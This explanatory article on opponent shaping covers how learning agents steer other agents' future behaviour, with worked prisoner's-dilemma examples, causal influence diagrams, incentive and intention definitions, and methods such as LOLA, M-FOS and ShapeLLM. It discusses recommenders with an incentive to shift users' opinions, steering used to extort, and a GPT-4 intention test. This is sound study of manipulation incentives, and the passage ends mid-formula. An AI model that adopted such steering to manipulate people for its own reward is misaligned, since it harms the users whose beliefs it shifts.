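# Policies that steer another agent's future behaviour: how they work and when they become manipulative

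## Background: the steering agent, the target agent and the two levels of play

A steering policy is a rule of behaviour that one agent follows to influence how a second agent will behave later. For example, suppose a football team has signed a new player who does not yet know its playbook, the attack and defence plans the others have practised, and his teammates have not yet learned to use his skills. The coach sets drills to improve how the player will play next month. The drills have little value as football in themselves, since nobody wins them and they leave out most of what makes a match hard. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) uses this example and argues that neither showing the player what to do nor promising him a reward for doing it works very well here. It argues that a series of drills does work when they come closer and closer to the real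 game, until the team plays a full match whose rules the coach can no longer change.

The coach is the *steering agent*, the one who chooses a policy for its effect on someone else's later behaviour. The player is the *target agent*, though a target can also be a program. A single drill or match is the *inner interaction*. The whole series of drills and matches is the *meta-game*, in which each step is an entire drill or match and the player may have changed between steps. The coach's goal for the whole series, such as the team's points at the end of the season, is the *meta-level objective*.

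Neither the player nor the coach pursues the points directly. The player need not pursue them at all; he may be thinking of his place in the side, or of nothing beyond the drill. The coach's separate moves do not maximise them, since a drill earns no points. Steering also covers cases where only one of these holds. A parent who fits safety wheels to a child's bicycle and gradually raises them (also an example from Rabinovich and colleagues) shares the child's goal, but no ride on safety wheels is a ride on an ordinary bicycle. A shopkeeper's discount may bring in the most money today and also turn the buyer into a regular. The discount is then the best move even for that day, but the buyer has no interest in the shop's takings.

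In research on learning programs, the steering agent is usually one of the players and can act only through its own play, unlike a coach, who changes the game's conditions from outside. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how an agent in this position can influence another agent's future policy even though it cannot rewrite it. The other agent learns from recent experience, which includes both agents' actions.

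### How a learning agent changes its behaviour

Most of this research uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the standard definitions (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). An agent observes the current state of its environment, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate outcome was. The agent's *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single match. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

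An ordinary learning agent maximises its return within each episode, so it will accept a bad move now for a better position later in that episode. A steering agent accepts short-term losses for later gains across many episodes, and the target learns between them.

A *best reply* is the policy that earns an agent the highest return against a particular policy of the other side, assuming the other side doesn't change it. Most learning programs cannot work out a best reply in one go, so they move towards one in small steps. A policy depends on numbers called parameters (in a neural network, the weights). For each parameter, the learning algorithm estimates how steeply the return would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then shifts each parameter in the direction that raises the return, by its slope times a setting called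 the learning rate. In symbols, the parameters θ become θ + α∇V, where V is the expected return, ∇V its gradient and α the learning rate.

### The prisoner's dilemma

One small game turns up throughout this literature. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
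| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an introduction for newcomers, presents the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma as years in prison. Each player serves one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does, so both defect and do worse than if both had cooperated.

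Suppose both players learn by gradient steps. Let p be the probability that the first player cooperates in a single round, and q the probability that the second does. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the first player an expected reward of 2q − p − 2, so its own cooperation lowers its reward by 1 and the other player's raises it by 2. If both probabilities start at 0.5, each player expects −1.5. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes p down to 0.4, which would raise the first player's expected reward to −1.4 if q stayed at 0.5. But the second player takes the same step, so q also falls to 0.4 and both expect −1.6. Each step would improve the reward of the player taking it if the other player did not change, but as both continue to learn this way, their expected rewards fall towards −2.

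A *naive learner* is an agent that learns to improve its own reward while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its move on what happened in earlier rounds. Five probabilities fully describe a policy that remembers only the previous round: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. *Tit-for-tat*, which Robert Axelrod's tournaments of computer strategies made famous, is among the simplest such policies. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

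Defecting is the best reply both to a player who always defects and to one who always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating can be the best reply. If a player facing tit-for-tat counts each round 0.96 times as much as the one before, cooperating forever gives a total of −25. Defecting forever gives 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one, for a total of −48. A single defection followed by a return to cooperation gains 1 at once and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperation is the best reply whenever the next round counts more than half as much as the present one.

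A learner may not find a better reply even when one exists. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained fifty pairs of naive learners on the repeated game, with the payoffs above and the same weight of 0.96. The pairs ended with an average payoff of −1.98 a round, very close to the payoff for mutual defection.

Even a learner that faces tit-for-tat from the beginning needs some way to notice it. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tests tit-for-tat against two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Its payoffs, unlike those above, are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.95, close to full cooperation, against a learner that remembered its own previous move, but only 1.38 against a learner with no memory.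 The memoryless learner could not connect a punishment with the defection that caused it, so it mostly failed to learn to cooperate.

### Predicting, adapting and changing

An agent that deals with another agent repeatedly can predict the other's behaviour, adapt to it, or change it. Only the last is steering. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that must slow the traffic around it ahead of congestion or roadworks, and that meets the same human driver on the same commute every day. On the first day the car brakes and the driver, being cautious, brakes too. But if the car braked for no visible reason, the driver overtakes it without hesitation the next time.

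The car *predicts* when it infers from the last meeting whether the driver will follow or overtake today. It *adapts* when it picks the response that suits the prediction. If the driver is likely to overtake, it slows gradually to keep him behind it as long as possible, and if he is likely to follow, it can brake straight away. It *changes* the driver when it earns his trust over several meetings, so that he follows on the day there are roadworks. A sudden stop may give the best result today but worse results in the following weeks, so Xie and colleagues trained their agents on reward summed over many interactions instead of on each interaction separately. They tested the method in simulation and on two robot arms playing air hockey, where one arm learned to get the other to aim at the spots the first could block best.

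*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that most of what researchers know about a single learner breaks down when several agents learn at once, because each must adapt to others that are also changing. An agent can adapt well and still take those changes as given. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from shaping how others learn, noting that many existing methods model another agent's policy, its intentions or even its beliefs about others' beliefs, but have no way of actively influencing its learning.

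Predicting how another agent will learn is not steering either, though the two are easily confused. Foerster and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that predicts the other agent's next learning step and finds the best reply to the result. Their own method accounts for how the agent's policy changes that step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a forecasting agent predicts that q will fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and chooses p accordingly, while a steering agent looks for a way to make q rise. It has no way to do so in a single round, because the second player's slope is −1 for every value of p. In the repeated game, the slope depends on how the first player responds to a defection, so the steering agent can influence how q changes.

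The boundary is less sharp in practice than in these examples. Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, point out that a Q-learner with a low learning rate acts a bit like a teacher, because it changes slowly and the other agent has to adjust to it. Every agent influences the agents it meets, but a steering policy is selected because of that influence, so a record of the moves alone may not show whether an agent was steering.

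### Where the idea came from

One of the three lines of work that lead into this subject concerns teaching and the design of incentives. Rabinovich and colleagues distinguish teaching by demonstration, by reward and punishment, and by changing the environment, and they model the third mathematically. Their learner maximises its own reward, knows nothing of the teacher, and always assumes that current conditions will last. In one experiment, the learner had to cross a hilly grid of sixteen cells, and the teacher could change how likely each move was to succeed. The teacher got the learner to go round the edge instead of taking the shortest route in four rounds of learning. Without a teacher, the learner had also needed four rounds to find the shortest route.

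The result has two limitations. The teacher had an exact model of how the learner computed its policy, which no coach has. The terrain was also still slightly altered when the learner settled on the detour, so the experiment does not show that the learner would have kept taking it after the teaching ended.

In game theory, Littman and Stone call a player a *follower* if it maximises its own payoff on the assumption that its behaviour has no effect on its opponent, and a *leader* if it takes the follower's response into account when it chooses. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership, after a model in which one firm moves first and the others respond. Leading does not always help. Knobbout and Vreeswijk give a game in which the second player receives nothing whatever happens. Because that player is indifferent to every outcome, no promise or threat can influence it, and the first player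 can do no better than watch and respond.

The most recent line of work is in multi-agent learning. Foerster and colleagues believed that theirs was the first method that aimed to shape another agent's learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The field that followed is called *opponent shaping*, although the other agent may well be a partner. Their method looks one learning step ahead. Later methods treat the problem as the two-level game of the coaching example, and *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the schedule. The steering agent plays a series of episodes with the target, which updates its policy after each one. The steering agent remembers what has happened but keeps its own parameters fixed until the series ends. It then updates them once, learning from the whole course of the target's learning, and begins another series.

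Foerster and colleagues argue that the work matters in practice because learning agents will probably take an active part in human society, dealing with people and with one another where interests partly conflict, and naive learners fail at even the simplest problem of this kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that the technique that gets a target to cooperate can also be used to extort it, so that cooperation is the target's best reply but the steering agent takes the larger share of the gain.

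A system that learns from the agents it interacts with can also be the target. Foerster and colleagues mention fleets of autonomous cars. The cars' policies stay fixed on the road, but the operator periodically trains new ones on data from the fleet. Nearby drivers supply part of that data, whether or not they mean to teach the cars anything.

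## How an instrumental action differs from direct optimisation

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better move whatever the other player does. A steering agent may still cooperate because cooperating changes what the target does in a later episode. A two-episode game is enough to show this.

Each episode is one round, with the payoffs given earlier. The target cooperates in the first episode, and in the second it repeats the steering agent's last move. The steering agent knows this, and its meta-level objective is the sum of its own two payoffs. It has four possible plans:

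| Steering agent's plan | Target's moves | Steering agent's total | Target's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, defect | Cooperate, defect | 0 − 2 = −2 | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, defect | 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 + 0 = −3 |

The steering agent does best by cooperating and then defecting. Cooperating in the first episode earns it −1, which is 1 less than the 0 it would have earned by defecting. In the second episode, it earns 2 more than it otherwise would, because the target cooperates instead of defecting.

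The final defection is *direct optimisation*, which means choosing the action with the best result while treating the target's behaviour as fixed. The steering agent has no later episode to influence. The opening cooperation is an *instrumental action*, chosen because of what it makes the target do later. It has no other value here. Against a target that always cooperates, the steering agent gets 0 by defecting twice and −1 by cooperating first and then defecting.

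### Holding the target's response fixed

The comparison with the always-cooperating target suggests a general test. We assume the target would respond as it does to the steering agent's actual plan, whatever the agent did, and work out the best plan again. If the new plan no longer includes an action, that action's effect on the target was needed to justify it. In the example, the target cooperates in the second episode. With that response fixed, the best plan no longer includes the opening cooperation but still includes the final defection.

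Fixing the response at defection gives the same answer, because defecting first earns −2 in total and cooperating first earns −3. The choice of fixed response could matter in a game where the best move depends on what the other player does. The formal accounts of intention described below usually fix the response at whatever the agent's actual policy would produce.

The test requires a model of the target because it depends on how the target would have responded to a move the steering agent never made. A record of one play of the game doesn't show this. For example, if the steering agent cooperates first, a target that copies it and a target that always cooperates will respond identically. To explain why the steering agent acted as it did, we need the agent's own model of the target. An agent that wrongly believes its target is a copier will cooperate first for instrumental reasons, even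 though this doesn't change the target's behaviour.

A trained steering agent makes its opening move before it has observed the target. If an experimenter swaps in a target that always cooperates but doesn't give the program this information, a program with fixed parameters will still open with cooperation, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the move was not instrumental. To avoid this error, the experimenter has to give the program information about the change or retrain it with the new target.

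The test can also mislead when an action has several reasons behind it, because it detects influence only when the influence decides the choice. The shopkeeper's discount, for example, is the best move for today and also turns a buyer into a regular. Suppose the discount brings in 10 today, against 8 without it, and the buyer comes back next week and spends another 5 only after getting a discount. The discount then earns 15 in all, and no discount earns 8. If the buyer were certain to come back anyway, the shopkeeper would compare 15 with 13 and would still give the discount. The best action hasn't changed, so the test detects no influence, even though a third of the takings come from the buyer's changed behaviour.

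### Causal influence diagrams

In a system with many variables, it is harder to see which responses to hold fixed. Researchers therefore draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of a decision problem with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls chance nodes "structure nodes".

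An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes that variable before choosing. The arrows never form a loop.

The diagram shows only which variables influence which. Calculating their values also requires a function for each chance and utility node that gives its value from the nodes that point to it and from random factors outside the diagram. The decision node has no such function until the agent adopts a policy. An analyst can then set any variable to a chosen value, leave the other functions unchanged and compute the consequences. This is called an intervention, and holding the target's response fixed is an example.

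In the two-episode game, the steering agent's opening move is the decision node, the target's second move is a chance node, and each episode's payoff is a utility node. Arrows run from the opening move to the first payoff and to the target's second move, and from the target's second move to the second payoff. The steering agent also makes a decision in the second episode, but defecting is always best in the last episode, so the diagram can treat that move as settled.

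Where later decisions are less obvious, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. Everitt and colleagues restrict their definitions to a single decision partly because this is enough to represent an agent choosing a policy for an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But the diagram no longer shows which individual moves the agent has an incentive to make.

### The instrumental control incentive

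An *instrumental control incentive* is a formal condition under which an agent gains utility by influencing a given variable. Let D be the decision, X the variable and U the agent's total utility. Write X_d for the value that X would have if the agent chose d. Then U(X_d) is the utility that results when the agent follows its policy in every other respect but X takes the value it would have had under d. If o stands for what the agent observes before deciding, there is an instrumental control incentive on X when, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

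E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E is the expected value under that policy.

In the game, X is the target's second move and the optimal policy earns −1. If d is defection, the steering agent still cooperates in the first episode, for −1, but the target responds as if the steering agent had defected. The second episode then gives −2, for a total of −3. Since −3 differs from −1, the steering agent has an instrumental control incentive on the target's second move. If the target always cooperates, changing d does not affect X, both sides of the formula equal 0, and there is no incentive.

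Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain the condition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. The agent has an incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility. With two copies, the steering agent in the game could show the target cooperation while defecting, and would earn 0 in both episodes. It earns −1 because the move it shows the target is also the move it has to play.

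The definition excludes cases where an agent would benefit from a change it cannot bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately. But this doesn't affect how the program plays if none of its moves can make that happen.

The diagram alone is often enough to rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The agent cannot change X without a path from the decision to X, and it gains nothing by changing X unless a path leads from X to utility.

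The proof of the converse starts from any diagram with such a path. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is set to zero. The agent's choice of 0 or 1 then arrives unchanged as its utility, so the agent has an incentive to control every variable on the path. This shows that the incentive exists in some system with those arrows, though it need not exist in all of them. For example, the diagram for the copying target also fits a target that always cooperates, since a function can ignore one of its inputs.

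Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both the posts and the resulting opinions influence the clicks. The user's original opinions also matter, but the posts cannot change them. So the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the clicks, as the designers wanted, and on the influenced opinions, but not on the original ones. For example, a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system could gain by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

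This argument is based on a simple diagram, with no measurements of a real recommender. How much such a system could gain depends on how much posts change opinions and how much opinions change clicks. Designers can remove the path through opinions by changing what they reward. But Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. A recommender with an incentive to change moods but not opinions might still choose the same posts.

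### Influence as a means, as a side effect, or not at all

A small change to the two-episode game turns the influence into a side effect. Suppose the steering agent plays only the first episode with the target, and the target plays the second with a stranger, still copying the steering agent's last move. The steering agent now defects, because 0 is better than −1, and the target then defects against the stranger. The steering agent has changed the target's behaviour but gains nothing from this. In the diagram, a path runs from the steering agent's decision to the target's second move, but no path continues from there to the steering agent's utility.

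*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the *impact incentive* to cover this kind of case. An analyst picks a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it further than the threshold from its value under the baseline.

In the game with the stranger, suppose the baseline is cooperation, and the distance is 1 if the target's second move differs from its move under the baseline and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy is to defect, which gives a distance of 1, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. If the baseline were defection, there would be no impact incentive, even though the steering agent would behave in the same way. Whether there is an impact incentive therefore depends partly on what the analyst thinks would normally have happened.

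The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is looser than the one for a control incentive. The variable and some utility node must both lie downstream of the decision, but they need not lie on the same path, so an impact incentive can arise whether the influence is a means or a side effect. Neither incentive is possible without a path from the decision to the variable. For example, if the steering agent knows that its target always cooperates, it can leave out the arrow from its opening move to the target's second move, which leaves no path between them.

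In the recommender, the two kinds of influence are harder to separate. Carey describes persuasive videos that a user would want to click on even before any change in preferences. The system shows them because they already attract clicks, and the user's opinions change as a side effect. But opinions also influence clicks, so the diagram contains the path that a control incentive requires. Determining whether the change in opinion is a means to more clicks requires knowing the functions and applying the formula.

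The user's opinions may end up the same in either case, but the difference matters for predicting what the agent will do next. If someone finds a way to protect the user's opinions from the videos, an agent that benefits from changing those opinions has a reason to look for another way to do it, while an agent that changes them as a side effect does not.

### Accounts of intention

A control incentive concerns what an optimal agent would gain from influencing something. Intention, which some accounts of manipulation require, concerns why a particular agent did what it did. The best-known formal definition of intention is close to the fixed-response test. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) counts an outcome as intended, roughly, if the agent would have acted differently had the action made no difference to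 whether that outcome occurred. To determine what the agent would have done, the paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs about how the world works.

Their opening example is the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. Someone who pulls the lever to save the five would still pull it if doing so had no effect on whether the man died, so his death is not intended under the definition above. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If pulling the lever had no effect on whether the trolley hit him, there would be no reason to pull it. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this variant.

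*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this definition. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car's destruction were guaranteed. In general, an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed. In the two-episode game, defecting twice with the target's cooperation guaranteed gives 0, which is at least as good as −1, so the steering agent intends the target to cooperate in the second episode.

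Ward and colleagues also cover actions taken for several reasons. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another policy as good as the chosen one. In the shopkeeper's case, the value of giving no discount rises to 13 if next week's 5 is guaranteed, to only 10 if today's 10 is guaranteed, and to 15, the value of giving the discount, if both are. Because both guarantees are needed, the shopkeeper intends both outcomes, including the buyer's return, which the simple test did not identify as intended.

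Ward and colleagues argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention goes wrong for particular outcomes because it requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. Suppose a recommender is rewarded most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. The older definition implies that the recommender intends the user to watch only in this case. Under their definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

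Carey calls these earlier definitions *additive intent*, because they give a worse policy the benefit of the better policy's influence. He adds *subtractive intent*, which takes that benefit away from the better policy. In the game, cooperating and then defecting earns −1 with the influence and −3 without it. Since −3 is no better than the −2 from defecting twice, subtractive intent is present too. Subtractive intent is closer to the control incentive, which requires only that removing the influence change the agent's utility. For the shopkeeper, removing the buyer's return lowers the value of the discount from 15 to 10, so there is a control incentive on the return. But 10 is still more than the alternative's 8, so there is no subtractive intent towards the return on its own.

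Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, a path from the decision through the variable to utility. But the diagram for intent has to represent the agent's beliefs, whereas the control incentive is usually a claim about the actual environment. Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

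### What a diagram leaves open about a trained system

Nobody can simply read a neural network's beliefs from its weights, so Ward and colleagues propose a test based on behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for its original behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with the definition based on beliefs when the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only when it strictly gains.

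The researchers tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. In one demonstration, they instructed it to make a user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended the user to say "monkey" as an instrumental step. But the researchers had told GPT-4 both the goal and the step, so the demonstration shows that the test works in a clear case and is not evidence that models steer people without being asked to.

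Another demonstration gave a misleading result, or at least one that is hard to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, the test implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The extra sentence may have revealed to the model that the instructions were for making C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach him before. Or the model already had this information, and the mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and it is hard to write a sentence for a language model that does only that.

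A diagram based on the training reward can also be wrong about what the trained system pursues. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on the video game CoinRun, where the reward was a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. A diagram of the training would show an incentive to reach the coin. But the program had learned to go right, so when researchers put the coin in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level. A version trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin.

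Whether an influence counts as instrumental or as a side effect can also depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey considers a program that makes one decision using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The decision changes the next state of the environment, which affects the reward. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, the diagram has a path from the decision to the utility through the next state, which allows a control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, and its utility is that estimate, the path disappears because the estimate depends on the current state and the action. Any influence on the next state then counts as a side effect. The program is the same in both diagrams, and Carey notes that its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned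 to the reward.

Even a correct diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Carey adds that sometimes too little is known about the causes to draw one. In other cases, designers have enough experimental data to calculate the effects directly and don't need a diagram. A diagram is most useful when designers know which variables influence which, but not by how much. This is common because many of the arrows follow from their own design choices.

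Steering adds a problem because the target may adapt to the steering agent's policy. Carey notes that if another player can observe a policy and respond strategically, policies may influence one another along paths that the diagram doesn't show. An incentive that the criterion rules out could then exist. In the working group's post, Everitt and colleagues suggest relying on the single-decision criterion only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change under consideration. The copying target meets this condition because its rule never changes. A target that learns can also meet it if the diagram includes the target's policy after each episode and the learning rule that updates it. But if the target chooses its policy in anticipation of the steering agent's, a chance node with a fixed function no longer describes the target.

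## How a steering policy is defined, what it conditions on and how it is learned

In the meta-game, the target's learning is part of the steering agent's environment. Lu and colleagues define the meta-game formally and train a steering agent on it using Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS). "Model-free" means the steering agent learns from the results of its choices and needs no formula for how the target learns.

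### The meta-game step by step

In M-FOS, the *meta-state* is the pair of policies that the two agents used in the last episode. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each policy consists of five probabilities, so the meta-state is a list of ten numbers. The *meta-action* is the steering agent's policy for the next episode, which is a list of five numbers. At this level, the steering agent chooses how it will respond to whatever the target does during the episode, rather than choosing individual moves.

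The *meta-reward* is the steering agent's return from that episode. The *transition* to the next meta-state includes the target's update, in which its learning algorithm uses the episode to produce a new policy. The update can be partly random, since a target that learns from a sample of games learns something slightly different from each sample.

Write φₜ for the steering agent's policy in episode t, ψₜ for the target's policy, and R(φₜ, ψₜ) for the steering agent's return. M-FOS maximises the expected value of

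J = R(φ₀, ψ₀) + R(φ₁, ψ₁) + … + R(φ_T, ψ_T)

where ψₜ₊₁ = f(φₜ, ψₜ) and f is the target's learning rule. The choice of φₜ changes the return of episode t, and through f it also changes the policy that the target brings to every later episode. Direct optimisation ignores the effect through f.

A neural network called the meta-policy chooses each φₜ. Its own parameters, θ, determine how it gets from what it has observed to the next φ. Training goes as follows:

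1. Give both agents random starting policies.
2. Play an episode.
3. Let the target update its policy with its own learning algorithm, and let the meta-policy choose the steering agent's next policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the series ends, which in the prisoner's dilemma is after 100 episodes.
5. Update θ to increase J, and return to step 1.

Because every series starts afresh, the steering agent can compare how a target develops under different values of θ. This requires a supply of targets that can be restarted. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096, which is easy with simulated learners but impossible with one particular person.

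Lu and colleagues tried two ways of carrying out step 5. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes a choice more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. A genetic algorithm makes many randomly altered copies of a network, keeps the one that scores best and alters it again. For each opponent, they report the better of the two results, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

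"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" describes its method, M-FOS, as needing no access to the target's learning algorithm or rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the meta-policy directly reads the five probabilities that define the target's policy, which no agent could do with a stranger. The Coin Game experiment is more realistic because the meta-policy receives only a record of play from the last episode. In this game, two players collect coins on a small grid. Each player has a colour and loses points when the other takes a coin of that colour.

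### What the policy conditions on

Since θ stays fixed during a series, a steering agent can adapt to a particular target only through the information its policy receives. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) calls the series a trial and divides this information into *history*, which is what has happened so far in the current episode, and *context*, which is the record of the whole trial so far. Context shows how the target has been changing.

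Tit-for-tat needs only the current episode's history, because it copies the target's last move. But suppose the target cooperated in 30% of rounds in the first episode, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. A steering agent that sees only the current episode cannot tell this target from one that has always cooperated 80% of the time. The difference matters if the agent must decide whether to keep rewarding cooperation or start exploiting it.

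Khan and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show how a lack of memory limits a steering agent. Without memory, the agent has to play the same mix of moves throughout the trial. If the mix favours rock, the target learns to play paper. The only safe mix is one third of each, which gains nothing on average. With memory, the steering agent can notice that the target has moved to paper and switch to scissors. Context also helps when targets differ, because the way a target's play changes between episodes is evidence of its learning rate and goals.

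The Coin Game version of M-FOS handles the two kinds of information with separate networks. An outer network takes the record of the last episode and produces a list of numbers, the *conditioning vector*. Throughout the next episode, an inner network chooses moves based on this vector and its observations of the grid. Its memory starts each episode empty. Lu and colleagues train both networks together without specifying what the numbers in the vector stand for, so the vector comes to carry whatever information raises the total return.

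Khan and colleagues argue that a steering policy needs only one network. Their method, SHAPER, uses a recurrent network with a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises its observations so far. The network updates the hidden state at every move, carries it over from one episode to the next, and clears it only at the end of the trial, so the hidden state holds both history and context. SHAPER also chooses moves directly, so it doesn't have to learn a separate set of outputs for controlling another network.

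Targets usually learn from many games at once. If SHAPER plays 100 games in parallel, each of its 100 hidden states records only one game, but the target's next policy depends on all 100 games. Khan and colleagues therefore tried mixing each hidden state with the average of the batch. This helped M-FOS in some environments, but SHAPER usually worked without it.

Most language models are transformers, which have no hidden state to carry from one episode to the next. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the approach with ShapeLLM, a method that writes the memory into the prompt. At each round, the steering model receives the rules of the game, the last pair of moves, and a count of how often each outcome has occurred earlier in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, and the steering model updates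 its parameters only at the end of the trial.

The counts keep the prompt short, whereas a full record would grow with every round. The model can also use their sum to estimate how far the trial has gone. But the counts omit the order of moves. If the steering model has cooperated throughout, a target that cooperated for 40 rounds and then defected for 40 produces the same counts as one that did the reverse, and only the last pair of moves helps the model distinguish them.

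Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone could explain the steering. An ordinary learner given a summary of the current episode still failed to steer its opponent. But that learner saw nothing from earlier episodes and was also trained to maximise the return of a single episode, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from context and how much from the longer objective.

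In 2020, Xie and colleagues used a more compact form of context in a method called Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI). It represents how the target will behave in the next interaction as a short list of numbers, called the *latent strategy*. For the driver who meets the same autonomous car every day, these numbers might capture whether he intends to follow the car or overtake it. LILI assumes that the strategy stays constant during an interaction but can change between interactions in response to what happened.

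The steering agent never observes the other agent's strategy, so it has no labelled examples of strategies to learn from. LILI trains two networks on pairs of consecutive interactions. An encoder turns the record of one interaction into a latent strategy, and a decoder uses this to predict what happens in the next interaction, given the steering agent's own actions. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error. The policy then chooses each action based on the current state and the predicted strategy.

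LILI's incentive to influence the target comes only from adding up rewards over many interactions, without a special reward for influence. The encoder uses only the last interaction, which works if that interaction contains enough information about the target. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some targets, such as other reinforcement learners, may not have strategies that can be predicted this way.

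| Method | Information about the current episode | Information about earlier episodes |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS (Coin Game) | Inner network's memory | Conditioning vector from the outer network |
| SHAPER | Hidden state | The same hidden state, kept until the trial ends |
| ShapeLLM | Last pair of moves and running counts | The same running counts, kept until the trial ends |
| LILI | Current state of the environment | Latent strategy predicted from the last interaction |

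### Anticipating one learning step

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), by Foerster and colleagues, is the earliest method of opponent shaping. It calculates the target's response, so it needs no series of episodes to learn from. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the steering agent and the target, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns, which depend on both sets of parameters. A naive learner would change θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), whereas LOLA changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step the target is about to take.

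LOLA assumes that the target is a naive learner with learning rate η, so that

Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

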